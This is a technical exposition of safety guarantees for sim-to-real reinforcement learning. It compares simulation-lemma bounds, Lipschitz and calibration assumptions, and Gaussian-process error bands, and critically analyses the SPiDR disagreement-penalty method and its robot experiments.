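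Total variation does not depend on how far apart the states are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a system that moves at random by $+c_1$ or $-c_1$ and a model that moves by $+c_2$ or $-c_2$. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$, but total variation takes its maximum value of 1 whenever the outcomes differ, however slightly. For a deterministic simulator that is always slightly off, the bound at $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$ is 9,900, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

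Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the classical bound can exceed the largest possible cost. The classical proof adds the same share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr track how much probability the model and the real system still have in common, and obtain a bound that cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

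In Lobel and Parr's worst case, translated into costs, the simulated robot never falls, while the real one falls with probability 2% at each step and never gets up. With a cost of 1 per step on the ground and $\gamma=0.99$, the classical bound is 198. Lobel and Parr's bound is 66.4, which is exactly the real robot's expected discounted cost. The Wasserstein bound is also 66.4, provided $L$ comes from the true cost values, which are 100 for a fallen robot and 66.4 for a standing one. A fall adds only 33.6 because a standing robot will probably fall soon anyway, but the classical bound counts the full 100 for each fall.

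### Contacts, and a constant nobody knows

Everything now depends on $L$. Suppose that two nearby states end up at most $K$ times as far apart after one step, and that the cost changes by at most $K_c$ per unit of distance. After $t$ steps the two runs are at most $K^t$ times their original distance apart, and adding up the discounted cost differences gives

$$L\le K_c\sum_{t\ge 0}(\gamma K)^t=\frac{K_c}{1-\gamma K}\qquad\text{if }\gamma K<1.$$

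Substituting this into the bound gives the value-error result of Asadi and colleagues, $\frac{\gamma K_c\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$, where $\Delta$ is the largest one-step Wasserstein error. They show this result is exact for some linear systems.

At $\gamma=0.99$ with $K_c=1$, the limit on $L$ is 9 for $K=0.9$, 100 for $K=1$ and 10,000 for $K=1.01$. For slightly larger $K$, the sum diverges and the argument gives no limit. $K$ is below 1 for a robot whose controller corrects small deviations, but a controller that amplifies them by 2% per step makes $K$ too large for the argument to give a limit. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same form for a model and policy running together. That bound also depends on how sharply the policy's actions change with the state, since an abrupt policy can separate nearby states even when the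 physics is smooth.

Contacts abruptly separate nearby states. In a grid world that Asadi and colleagues describe, an obstacle can block an agent in one position but not an agent in the neighbouring position, so the distance between them doubles in a single step. Similarly, a walking robot whose foot clears a stair edge by half a millimetre starts in almost the same state as one whose foot catches it. If the two states are 1 mm apart and have cost values of 0 and 50, $L$ is at least 50,000 per metre. A simulator error of 0.1 mm then adds 4.95 to the cost of every step, even on flat ground, where the error is harmless, because a single $L$ has to cover all states. This adds 495 over a run, so the penalized problem has no solution for any sensible budget.

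The cost function alone can break the condition. On the Unitree Go1 robot, As and colleagues assign a cost of 1 whenever any joint passes 75% of its limit, and 0 otherwise. Two states on either side of that threshold can be arbitrarily close while their immediate costs differ by 1, so in general no finite $L$ exists, although the paper's proof assumes one for every policy. A designer could fix this with a cost that rises gradually from 0 at, say, 70% of the limit to 1 at 75%. This cost is never lower than the original, so the safety argument still applies, but it also penalizes positions that previously had zero cost.

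Researchers disagree about how much it matters that $L$ is unknown. Yu and colleagues call the assumption "generally impossible to verify in our setting" and prefer the total-variation version unless they have prior knowledge of the system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) treats a similar assumption as unrestrictive because the constants can be estimated from data. But those are constants of the dynamics, and $L$ also depends on the policy and the cost. The steepest slope in a finite sample can also be well below the true maximum, especially if the sample doesn't include a foot catching an edge.

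Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee of As and colleagues applies to the training procedure, not to an individual policy on the real system. The inequality does hold for each policy, but only if $L$ and $W$ describe the real robot. Estimating either one requires data from that robot, which As and colleagues acknowledge.

### Exchanging the simulator and reality

Yu and colleagues prove a corresponding lower bound for reward. The real return is at least the discounted sum of $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$ along the path the model predicts, where $u$ is an upper limit on the model's error. The coefficient $\lambda$ is $\gamma L$ when the error is measured by Wasserstein distance and $\frac{\gamma r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$ when it is measured by total variation, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The per-step penalty in the total-variation case includes the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$,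 because the horizon limits how much one wrong state can change the return.

The algebra is the same for reward and cost, but errors in $\lambda$ have different consequences. If $\lambda$ is too large, a reward-maximizing robot acts too cautiously but still has a best policy, whereas a robot with a cost budget may have no permitted policy at all. If $\lambda$ is too small, the reward-maximizing robot gets less reward than predicted, while the robot with a cost budget becomes unsafe.

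The telescoping lemma also works with the two systems exchanged. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, take the values from the learned model and the states from the real system:

$$\big|V^{\hat p}-V^{p^\star}\big|\le\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p^\star,\pi}\big[\lVert\hat p(s,a)-p^\star(s,a)\rVert\big].$$

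Here $V^{\hat p}$ and $V^{p^\star}$ are the policy's expected returns under the two deterministic systems, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's value function. An engineer can examine that function, and training can penalize its steepness. Luo and colleagues still call the Lipschitz assumption strong and say that not every real environment satisfies it.

The drawback is that the expectation is over states the policy visits on the real system, so every new policy would need new real data. Luo and colleagues avoid this by using data from one reference policy and keeping the new policy close to it. That adds a term proportional to $\big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big)^2$, which is 9,801 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the two policies must be very similar. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also uses the simulator's values, with a fixed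 dataset and a factor for how well the data cover the policies. Neither approach is available for a robot that has never run, so As and colleagues use states they can simulate and accept an $L$ they can't inspect.

*IDEA* (2026), a method for transferring multi-agent controllers, instead uses a feedback controller to reduce the distance between the real and simulated next states, which shrinks the bound on the value gap. The proof again assumes that the value function is Lipschitz in simulation.

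Luo and colleagues also propose measuring an error by how much it changes the model's value, instead of by distance. A one-millimetre error would then matter a lot at a stair edge and hardly at all on flat ground, and the measure would not depend on the units of the state. But calculating it requires the real next state, so it can't replace the penalty before deployment.

### Low expected cost and never failing

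In the three-state example, the action that counts as safe sends the real robot to the costly state 60% of the time. It meets the definition because the budget limits only the average cost, and 5.4 is a high limit. Requiring that the robot never enter the costly state would rule out both actions.

A small budget does limit the probability of failure, but only for a while. Suppose failure is permanent and costs 1 per step. A robot that has failed by step $T$ incurs a discounted cost of at least $\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$, so

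$$\Pr(\text{failure by step }T)\le\frac{d\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 1, the probability of failing within 100 steps is at most 2.7%. For 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 steps per second, the formula gives a bound of 152%, which doesn't limit the probability. Discounting gives late failures little weight, so a policy can meet the budget and still be almost certain to fall eventually.

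Some methods, such as Sauté RL, constrain individual runs more directly. Sauté RL keeps a running total of the cost within each run and penalizes the policy once the total exceeds the budget, aiming to keep the cost within budget with high probability, not just on average. When As and colleagues tested it on a simulated pole-balancing task with altered dynamics, its policies still exceeded the budget if training had made no allowance for model error.

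To show that a robot never enters a failure state, we need to bound where it can be at each step. Asadi and colleagues prove that for a fixed sequence of actions, the error after $n$ steps is at most $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$. If the system is deterministic, the real robot is always within this distance of its predicted state. The robot is therefore safe if every predicted state is further from all failure states than the bound for that step.

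With a one-step error of 1 mm, the radius after 100 steps is just under 1 cm for $K=0.9$, 10 cm for $K=1$ and 2.6 m for $K=1.05$. $\Delta$ must bound the one-step error in every state the robot might reach, because one larger error can carry the robot outside the radius. If the dynamics are random, the Wasserstein distance limits only an average displacement, so a rare large deviation can still end in a failure state.

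## Under what assumptions does low disagreement guarantee low error?

Replacing the unknown distance $W(s,a)$ in the safety bound with disagreement assumes that the error is at most some multiple of the disagreement. Models can agree on a wrong answer, so this inequality needs further assumptions. Work on learned models either assumes the inequality or derives it from a limit on how rough the real dynamics can be. For simulator ensembles, As and colleagues try to derive it from the assumption that reality resembles a mixture of the simulators.

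### A band around the mean prediction

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, introduce an algorithm called H-UCRL and state the inequality as an assumption about its model. Let $f(s,a)$ be the real next state without noise, $\mu(s,a)$ the model's mean prediction, and $\sigma(s,a)$ its epistemic standard deviation. The model is *calibrated* in their sense if there is a number $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

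$$|f(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state }s\text{ and action }a.$$

The inequality must hold in every dimension of the state and after every model update, although $\beta$ may change between updates. It fails if the error falls outside the band for even one state and action, so it is stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires only that the right share of errors fall inside a stated range.

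To satisfy this assumption, $\beta$ must be at least as large as the largest ratio of error to spread anywhere. In the earlier example, five members predicted about 1.00 cm and the robot moved 1.20 cm, so the error was 14 times the spread. One such state forces $\beta$ to be at least 14, which widens the band everywhere, including where the models are accurate. If all members make exactly the same wrong prediction, $\sigma$ is zero and no $\beta$ is large enough, so the assumption already requires that the members are never wrong when they agree completely.

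If we assume the true dynamics lie inside the band, we can plan for the worst case within it. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) do this in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with an extension called RH-UCRL. They write every dynamics function inside the band as $\mu+\beta\sigma\eta$, where $\eta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ in each dimension, and search for the $\eta$ at each state that gives the policy the lowest reward. Since $\eta$ enters the model like an extra motor command, ordinary reinforcement-learning software can do this search. The minimum reward over all choices of $\eta$ is a lower bound on the policy's real reward. In practice a neural network outputs $\eta$, so the computed bound holds only if the network's $\eta$ gives the true minimum.

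The band has to hold only for one-step predictions, because the search chooses a new error at every step. Over many steps, these errors can add up to a large one. The proof for RH-UCRL bounds the distance between the real path and the pessimistic one after $h$ steps by $2\beta$ times the sum of the spreads along the real path, times a factor of at least $(1+L_f)^{h-1}$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics. With $L_f=1$, this factor exceeds 500,000 at step 20. A small one-step disagreement therefore guarantees a small error at the next step, but the bound is too loose to be useful over a long rollout. The pessimistic path that the search finds may stay much closer to the real one than this bound guarantees.

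### How a Gaussian process earns the band

A *Gaussian process* is a model that predicts the value of a function at a new point from its values at recorded points. It relies on a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which measures how similar two points are. Here each point $z$ is a state together with an action. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 over a distance called the length scale. With noise-free recordings at $z_1,\dots,z_N$, the prediction and its variance in one dimension are

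$$\mu(z)=\sum_i w_i f(z_i),\qquad \sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-\sum_i w_i\,k(z,z_i).$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the kernel and on where the recordings lie, but not on the recorded values.

Every kernel also defines a family of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm $\lVert f\rVert$ that is large for functions that vary sharply. Within this family, the value $f(z)$ is the inner product of $f$ with the function $k(z,\cdot)$. The prediction error is therefore an inner product too, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it:

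$$|f(z)-\mu(z)|=\Big|\Big\langle f,\;k(z,\cdot)-\sum_i w_i k(z_i,\cdot)\Big\rangle\Big|\le\lVert f\rVert\,\Big\lVert k(z,\cdot)-\sum_i w_i k(z_i,\cdot)\Big\rVert=\lVert f\rVert\,\sigma(z).$$

Expanding the last norm gives exactly the standard deviation. If the real dynamics have norm at most $B$, the band holds at every point with $\beta=B$.

The argument works because $\sigma(z)$ is the largest error the prediction could make at $z$ for any function of norm 1. The spread of five neural networks, by contrast, covers only the five functions that training produced. Suppose there is one recording and $B=2$. Half a length scale from the recording, $\sigma$ is 0.47 and the error is at most 0.94. Three length scales away, $\sigma$ is almost 1, so the limit is almost 2, its value with no recording.

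Real recordings contain noise, which makes the multiplier larger. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, use

$$\beta=B+\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K/\nu^2\big)+2\ln(m/\delta)},$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, $\nu$ describes the size of the noise, and $m$ is the number of state dimensions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the real dynamics then stay inside the band at every point and after every update. For six dimensions and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier starts at $B+3.1$. It grows as data arrive, but with a smooth kernel the spread near the data shrinks faster.

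Prajapat and colleagues use the band to let a robot learn its own dynamics safely. The robot starts in a region the designer knows is safe. The algorithm accepts a plan only if the robot would obey its constraints and end in the safe region under every dynamics function in the band and all permitted noise. Among these plans, it looks for one that could reach a point where the band is still wide. If the robot gets there, it records useful data. If it strays far from the plan, the deviation also provides information about the dynamics. They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the robot remains safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time. The noise limits how small that tolerance can be. They tested the method on car racing and drone flight.

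The guarantee requires a known value of $B$, which data alone can't determine because the real function may have a sharp feature between two recorded points. The kernel also rules out some functions entirely. Under the squared-exponential kernel, a bell-shaped bump narrower than about 71% of the length scale has no finite norm. A jump, such as a foot catching a stair edge, has no finite norm under any continuous kernel. A shorter length scale allows narrower bumps, but each recorded point then constrains the function over a smaller region, so the robot needs many more of them. The smoothness bound is an assumption about physics, and it is more plausible for a drone in the air than for a walking robot.

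### What a neural ensemble has instead

No similar argument connects disagreement among trained neural networks to their largest possible error. Prajapat and colleagues note that their method would work with other probabilistic models if those models had a comparable error bound. Curi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that neural networks are not generally calibrated, but wrote that recalibration could make them satisfy the assumption. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Curi wrote that there was no such guarantee for networks and offered recalibration as a practical measure.

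Recalibration is much weaker than the assumption, which requires the error in every dimension to lie within $\beta$ standard deviations at every state and action at once. For RH-UCRL, Curi and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data after each episode, train a five-member ensemble on the rest, and multiply its spread by a single factor. They choose the factor so that the share of held-out errors within each range is as close as possible to the predicted share, and then fix $\beta$ at 1. Even if the errors follow a normal distribution and the recalibration is perfect, 32% of them lie outside one standard deviation. For a state with ten independent dimensions, the chance that all ten errors lie inside is 2.2%.

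A larger $\beta$ would raise that percentage, but the held-out data come from the same episodes as the training data, so they contain no information about places that no earlier policy visited. A new policy may go there. A single $\beta$ for the whole state space also can't correct a spread that is too small on stairs and too large on flat ground.

The theory and most of the experiments therefore concern different models. Curi and colleagues prove that H-UCRL eventually approaches the best possible performance when the model is a suitable Gaussian process. They ran Gaussian processes only on a simulated pendulum and used neural ensembles for the larger tasks. All the RH-UCRL experiments used neural ensembles, and the results were good. When the team trained an adversary to topple a simulated pendulum, RH-UCRL was the only one of the methods tested that kept it balanced. This is evidence that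 planning against the band is useful, but it doesn't show that the real dynamics lie inside the band.

### When the real system is one of the simulators

A simulator ensemble can satisfy the same inequality for a different reason. Suppose that the simulator's equations are correct and only $k$ parameters are uncertain. The engineer draws each one independently and uniformly from a range that contains the true value. If the ranges are small, the prediction changes in proportion to each parameter. Parameter $j$ then shifts the prediction by at most some amount $x_j$ from the centre and contributes $x_j^2/3$ to the variance. The error of the mean is at most $\sum_j x_j$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2/3}$, so in a large ensemble

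$$|f-\mu|\le\sqrt{3k}\;\sigma.$$

The multiplier is 1.7 for one parameter and 6 for twelve. Under these conditions, low disagreement guarantees low error, and the engineer knows $\beta$ in advance.

The inequality fails if the equations leave something out, such as the delay in ANYmal's motors. A useful theorem for simulator ensembles must therefore cover the case where no parameter setting reproduces the real system.

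### A theorem for simulator ensembles

As and colleagues aim for such a theorem. Their main safety result, Theorem 4.2, guarantees that a policy that meets the budget with the published penalty also meets it in reality. That penalty contains the largest true distance, $\max_\xi W(p_\xi,p^\star)$, but the algorithm uses $\lambda v$, where $v$ is the summed variance of the simulators' sampled next states. Theorem C.8 in the appendix connects the two.

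That theorem uses the *mixture* $p_\mu$, which picks a simulator at random and draws the next state from it. It makes three assumptions:

- Reality and every simulator are close to the mixture. For every state and action, the KL divergences of $p^\star$ and of each $p_\xi$ from $p_\mu$ are at most some number $\kappa$.
- No two states are further apart than a finite diameter $D$.
- The simulators always disagree to some extent. The average distance between the sampled next states and their mean never falls below a constant $c_3>0$.

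The proof also treats the number of possible states, $S$, as finite, so an engineer would have to divide a continuous state space into cells. With $n$ sampled next states and probability at least $1-\alpha$, it arrives at

$$\max_\xi W(p_\xi,p^\star)\le\frac{2}{c_3}\,v+\Big(\frac43D+2c_3\Big)\kappa+2D\sqrt{\frac{2g}{n}}+\frac{4Dg}{3n}+4D\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa g}{n}},$$

$$\text{where}\quad g=\ln\frac1\alpha+(S-1)\ln\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{n}{S-1}\Big)\Big).$$

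The published statement replaces the coefficients with constants $C_1$ to $C_4$. Its list of the quantities they depend on omits $c_3$, although the proof gives $C_1=2/c_3$.

The proof starts by drawing one next state from a simulator and, independently, another from reality. Moving probability between the paired states is one way to turn one distribution into the other, so the average distance between the two states is at least $W$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two states is at most the sum of their distances from the sample mean.

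The next step replaces both distributions with the mixture. Their KL divergences from the mixture are at most $\kappa$, which limits how much each average changes, and these changes produce the terms in $\kappa$. The proof then replaces the mixture with the $n$ samples the computer drew, which adds the terms in $g/n$.

At this point the main term is twice the average distance of the samples from their mean. The algorithm penalizes a variance, so the last step uses $c_3$ to convert the distance into a variance. If a number $x$ is at least $c_3$, then $x\le x^2/c_3$. Applying this to the average distance, and a similar inequality to a leftover term, gives $\frac{2}{c_3}v$.

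### Does the bound say anything?

The final conversion from standard deviation to variance can make the bound much looser, because the constant $c_3$ can be no larger than the spread in the state where the simulators agree most closely. Suppose the samples lie on average 0.1 mm from their mean while a foot swings, and 10 mm from it at landing. Then $c_3$ is at most 0.1 mm, and the conversion raises the leading term at landing from 20 mm to at least $\frac{2}{0.1}\times10^2=2{,}000$ mm. A penalty on the standard deviation would avoid the conversion, since the same proof bounds the error by $(2+4\sqrt\kappa)\sqrt v$ plus the terms that contain $D$, without requiring a minimum spread.

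As and colleagues say they need the minimum spread because the variance underestimates any mismatch when all the predictions are identical. They consider the assumption mild, since many real systems have process and sensor noise. But the assumption applies to the simulators' samples, and deterministic simulators that differ only in friction make identical predictions for a foot in the air. The theorem excludes this case, which is the one that worries a designer.

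Because the first step uses independent pairs, the bound also counts as model error any randomness that the simulators reproduce correctly. For example, if a system moves to position 1 or 2 with equal probability and the simulators reproduce it perfectly, the true distance and $\kappa$ are both zero. But a simulated and a real next state drawn independently will differ half the time. Each lies 0.5 from the mean, so the bound is 1 even with unlimited samples.

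The term in $\kappa$ does not vanish as members are added or as the variance shrinks, and it is large for deterministic simulators, each of which puts all its probability in one cell. If that cell is the same for all of them, the spread is zero and the third assumption fails. If they occupy at least two cells, one of these cells holds no more than half of the mixture's probability, so a simulator in that cell has a KL divergence from the mixture of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. The term is then at least $\frac43\times0.69\,D=0.92D$. Since no error can exceed $D$, the bound can rule out only errors between $0.92D$ and $D$. The real system must also stay within the cells that the simulators reach, because otherwise its KL divergence from the mixture is infinite.

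The sampling terms are worse. With 1,000 states (only ten cells in each of three dimensions), eight members and 95% confidence, $g$ is about 1,010 and the square-root term $2D\sqrt{2g/n}$ is about 32 diameters. The next term adds 168. The distance can't exceed one diameter, so a bound of 200 is uninformative. The two terms sum to less than one diameter only with about 52,000 members, so the theorem can't explain why As and colleagues, who tested ensembles of up to 128, found that eight were enough to stay within budget in three simulated tasks.

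The proof also applies its concentration result to one state and action at a time, but safety depends on every state the policy visits. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of state–action pairs fixes this and changes $g$ by only about 1% in the example.

The main text draws a more modest conclusion from the theorem, that some $\lambda$ makes $\lambda v$ at least as large as the required penalty. This follows trivially from the assumptions, because the distance $W$ is at most $D$ and $v$ is at least $c_3^2$, so $W\le(D/c_3^2)\,v$. The same argument works for any signal that never falls below a positive constant, such as a random number between 1 and 2. The existence of such a $\lambda$ therefore doesn't show that $v$ is higher where the simulators are wrong.

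### Disagreement in the three-state example

The three-state example, again with $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 5.4, shows what happens when $v$ and the error are unrelated. The exact penalty is 0.9 for both actions.

All simulators in this example are identical, so they disagree only because each draws its next state at random. The first action leads to position 1 with probability 0.6 and to position 2 otherwise. With many simulators, the variance of the draws is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. For the second action it is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so the safe second action gets a slightly higher penalty than the unsafe first one. If the penalty instead used the spread of the simulators' mean predictions, it would be zero for both actions, and the method would reduce to plain domain randomization, which produces the unsafe policy. A zero spread would also violate the calibrated-model assumption for every $\beta$.

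With the penalty, the simulated costs become $5.4+0.24\lambda$ and $4.5+0.25\lambda$. The first action earns more reward, so training selects it as often as the budget allows. If $q$ is the probability of choosing it, the largest permitted value is

$$q=\frac{0.9-0.25\lambda}{0.9-0.01\lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the unsafe action | Real cost (budget 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.30 |
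| 1 | 73% | 6.06 |
| 2 | 45% | 5.81 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.56 |
| 3.6 | 0% | 5.40 |
| Above 3.6 | No policy meets the budget | – |

Only $\lambda=3.6$ gives a safe policy, because $3.6\times0.25$ equals the exact penalty of 0.9. Finding this value requires knowing the true error. Theorem C.8 doesn't help us choose $\lambda$, because its third assumption fails at the two end states, where the simulators never disagree. Even if we ignore those states and set $c_3=0.48$, the leading term alone requires $\lambda=\gamma L\cdot\frac{2}{c_3}=37.5$, more than ten times the largest value that allows any policy.

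In the robot experiments, As and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough, and that such a value can be chosen from prior knowledge of the simulator. In the three-state example, a starting value above 3.6 would leave no policy to deploy, and any value below 3.6 would be unsafe.

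### Which assumptions can an engineer check in advance?

An engineer can test some of these conditions by running the simulators, but every guarantee also includes at least one condition on the real system.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Can we check it without real data? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ensemble: error at most $\beta\sigma$ | The inequality itself, at every state and action | No. Even held-out real data test it only on average and where recordings exist |
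| Gaussian process: error at most $\beta\sigma$ | The real dynamics have norm at most a known $B$, and the noise is limited | No. $B$ has to come from knowledge of the physics |
| Correct simulator: error at most $\sqrt{3k}\,\sigma$ | The equations are right, the true parameters lie in the ranges, and their effects are proportional | Only the proportional effects |
| Theorem 4.2: real cost within budget | The penalty covers the true distance, and the cost value has a finite Lipschitz constant | No. Both depend on the real system |
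| Theorem C.8: error at most $\frac{2}{c_3}v$ plus other terms | Reality is close to the mixture | No |
| | Every simulator is close to the mixture | Yes, and deterministic simulators fail unless they all agree |
| | The state space is bounded | Usually, from the machine's physical limits |
| | The spread never falls below $c_3$ | Yes, at sampled states. It fails wherever the varied parameters have no effect |

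## How is disagreement used while a policy is being trained?

Training methods use disagreement even though it isn't guaranteed to cover a model's error. Most turn it into a penalty and leave the designer to find a suitable weight. On their conference slides, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", and their experiments test it as a heuristic.

### SPiDR line by line

SPiDR is short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It starts with a penalty weight $\lambda$, a distribution $\mu$ of physical parameters and an initial policy. The program draws $N$ simulators from $\mu$ to run the policy in. For each of them it draws $n$ more, which serve only to measure disagreement. Each of the $N$ running simulators then repeats six steps:

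1. The policy picks an action $a_t$ in the current state $s_t$.
2. The running simulator returns the next state, the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$.
3. The $n$ extra simulators start from the same $s_t$, apply the same $a_t$, and each return their own next state.
4. The program computes $v(s_t,a_t)$, the variance of those $n$ next states summed over the state's dimensions.
5. It replaces the cost with $\tilde c_t=c_t+\lambda v(s_t,a_t)$.
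6. It stores $(s_t,a_t,r_t,\tilde c_t)$, and the running simulator moves on to its own next state.

A solver for constrained problems then uses the stored data to look for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average penalized cost is at most $d$. Steps 3 to 5 are the only additions to ordinary domain randomization, and setting $\lambda=0$ removes their effect.

The solver needs no changes, because the penalty is already part of the recorded cost. As et al. used three solvers, pairing them with SAC and PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. At each update, CRPO changes the policy to reduce the cost if the estimated cost is over budget, and to raise the reward otherwise. A primal-dual solver maximises $J-m(\tilde C-d)$, where $\tilde C$ is the total penalized cost, and raises the multiplier $m$ for as long as the cost exceeds the budget. Sauté RL limits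 the cost of individual runs.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators. Sizes up to 32 lengthened training only slightly, because a graphics processor runs the simulators in parallel. With eight or more, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks, and adding more hardly changed the reward. This may be partly because the variance in their proof divides by $n$, so its expected value is $\frac{n-1}{n}$ of the variance of the whole simulator population. That fraction is zero for one simulator, half for two and 88% for eight. A small ensemble therefore has roughly the same average effect as a smaller $\lambda$. Going from 8 simulators to 128 raises the average penalty by only 13%.

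The policy does not need access to the full state. In another experiment, As and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, and computed the penalty from the simulator's exact state. Training took about 33 minutes instead of 30, and the policy met its budget under altered dynamics.

### A race car and a quadruped

In the first test on real hardware, As and colleagues used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The safety cost of a collision increased with the car's speed. They trained every policy only in simulation, repeated the training with five random seeds, and ran five trials on the real car. The policies trained with domain randomization kept the safety cost within budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the car. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget in both.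 They also earned more reward, because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal.

The second test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow randomly chosen commands to walk forwards, walk sideways or turn. It incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to its limit, because extreme positions can make the legs collide and damage the hardware. Each policy had ten trials, and all policies received the same sequences of commands. Domain randomization again met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR met it on the robot. Both lost a similar amount of reward in the transfer, so the penalty reduced the cost without making the robot noticeably worse at walking. The result was the same when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO in place of SAC.

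As and colleagues also tried RAMU, a robust method by Queeney and Benosman that uses risk measures to make the learning updates more cautious. It followed the commands in only 12% of trials (plus or minus 4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial without falling. But RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings and no domain randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed. The comparison is therefore better evidence for randomizing the simulator than for penalizing disagreement. The comparison with plain domain randomization isolates the effect of the penalty.

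### Six simulated tasks

Further experiments used one simulator for training and an altered one as a stand-in for reality. The alterations were things that the training simulators had not varied:

| Task | Varied during training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| CartpoleSwingup | Motor strength | Pole length |
| WalkerWalk | Motor strength | Torso length |
| QuadrupedRun | Strength of two groups of leg motors | Torso density, friction, strength of a third group |
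| HumanoidWalk | Strength of hip motors | Friction, strength of knee motors |
| PointGoal2 | Motor strength | Mass, damping |
| RaceCar | Parameters of a simple car model, including throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR stayed within the budget in all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it in all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks in which a robot walks, runs or swings up a pole. On RaceCar, SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget.

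In five of the six tasks, the simulators disagreed only about how strong the motors were. A motor's force is its strength $g$ times the action $a$, so the simulators' predictions differ roughly in proportion to $a$, and their variance is

$$v(s,a)\approx \operatorname{Var}(g)\,a^2\,h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ measures how strongly a force affects the next state. The penalty in these tasks is therefore close to a charge for effort that is higher in sensitive states. As and colleagues' own plots for the pole fit this description. Disagreement generally grows with the size of the action and, for any action other than zero, is highest when the pole is nearly upright, where it is least stable.

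This may explain how the penalty could protect the robot from errors that the simulators did not disagree about. Using less force to balance a pole is sensible if the pole might be longer than expected, even though its length did not vary across the simulators. It also suggests that a simple penalty on large actions might have given some of the same benefit, but As and colleagues did not include that baseline for these five tasks. The race car is some evidence against this explanation, because its reward already penalized large and abrupt actions and domain randomization still exceeded the budget. However, a penalty on reward is weaker than one counted against a fixed budget, because a policy can make up for lost reward by reaching the goal sooner.

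As and colleagues also compared the average penalty with the difference between each policy's test and training costs. The penalty was larger than the difference in all six tasks, though only slightly in HumanoidWalk. This suggests that the chosen $\lambda$ was large enough. It does not show whether $v$ was higher in the states where the simulator was wrong, since a large enough constant penalty would also have exceeded the difference.

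### Wider ranges and smaller budgets

On the race car, As and colleagues tested two simpler ways to make a policy more cautious. The first is to randomize more widely. In simulation, they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy trained with domain randomization still exceeded the budget in the test. A wider range adds sluggish cars as well as fast ones, so the average cost may not rise much. Changing the throttle setting also doesn't add the tyre forces that the training model lacked.

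The second is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. On the real car, training with budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost, but not by enough. With a budget of 0, the solver never found a policy that met the constraint, a known difficulty with such solvers. Tightening the budget by $k$ is the same as adding $k(1-\gamma)$ to the cost of every step, because the discounted sum of that constant is $k$. This added cost is the same on open floor as in a hard turn beside an obstacle, whereas SPiDR's varies with the state and action. Still, As and colleagues tried only two budgets, and one run failed because of the solver, so this is weak evidence that no constant added cost would work.

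### Choosing the weight

As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ in three steps:

1. Train in simulation, record $v$, and average it over states, actions and time. A rough order of magnitude is enough.
2. Choose a range of candidates for which $\lambda v$ is about 1, so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of an unsafe event. (The published formula reads $1/v\approx1$, but the explanation beside it only makes sense for $\lambda v\approx1$.)
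3. Run the policy trained with the largest candidate on the real system. Then try smaller values until the measured cost is close to the budget.

The suitable weight differs greatly between tasks because $v$ has different units and sizes in each. The real car was tested with weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. With a weight of 45, it met the budget and still reached the goal. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a weight of 0.6 kept the policy within budget for every range of motor strength tested, but reduced its reward somewhat.

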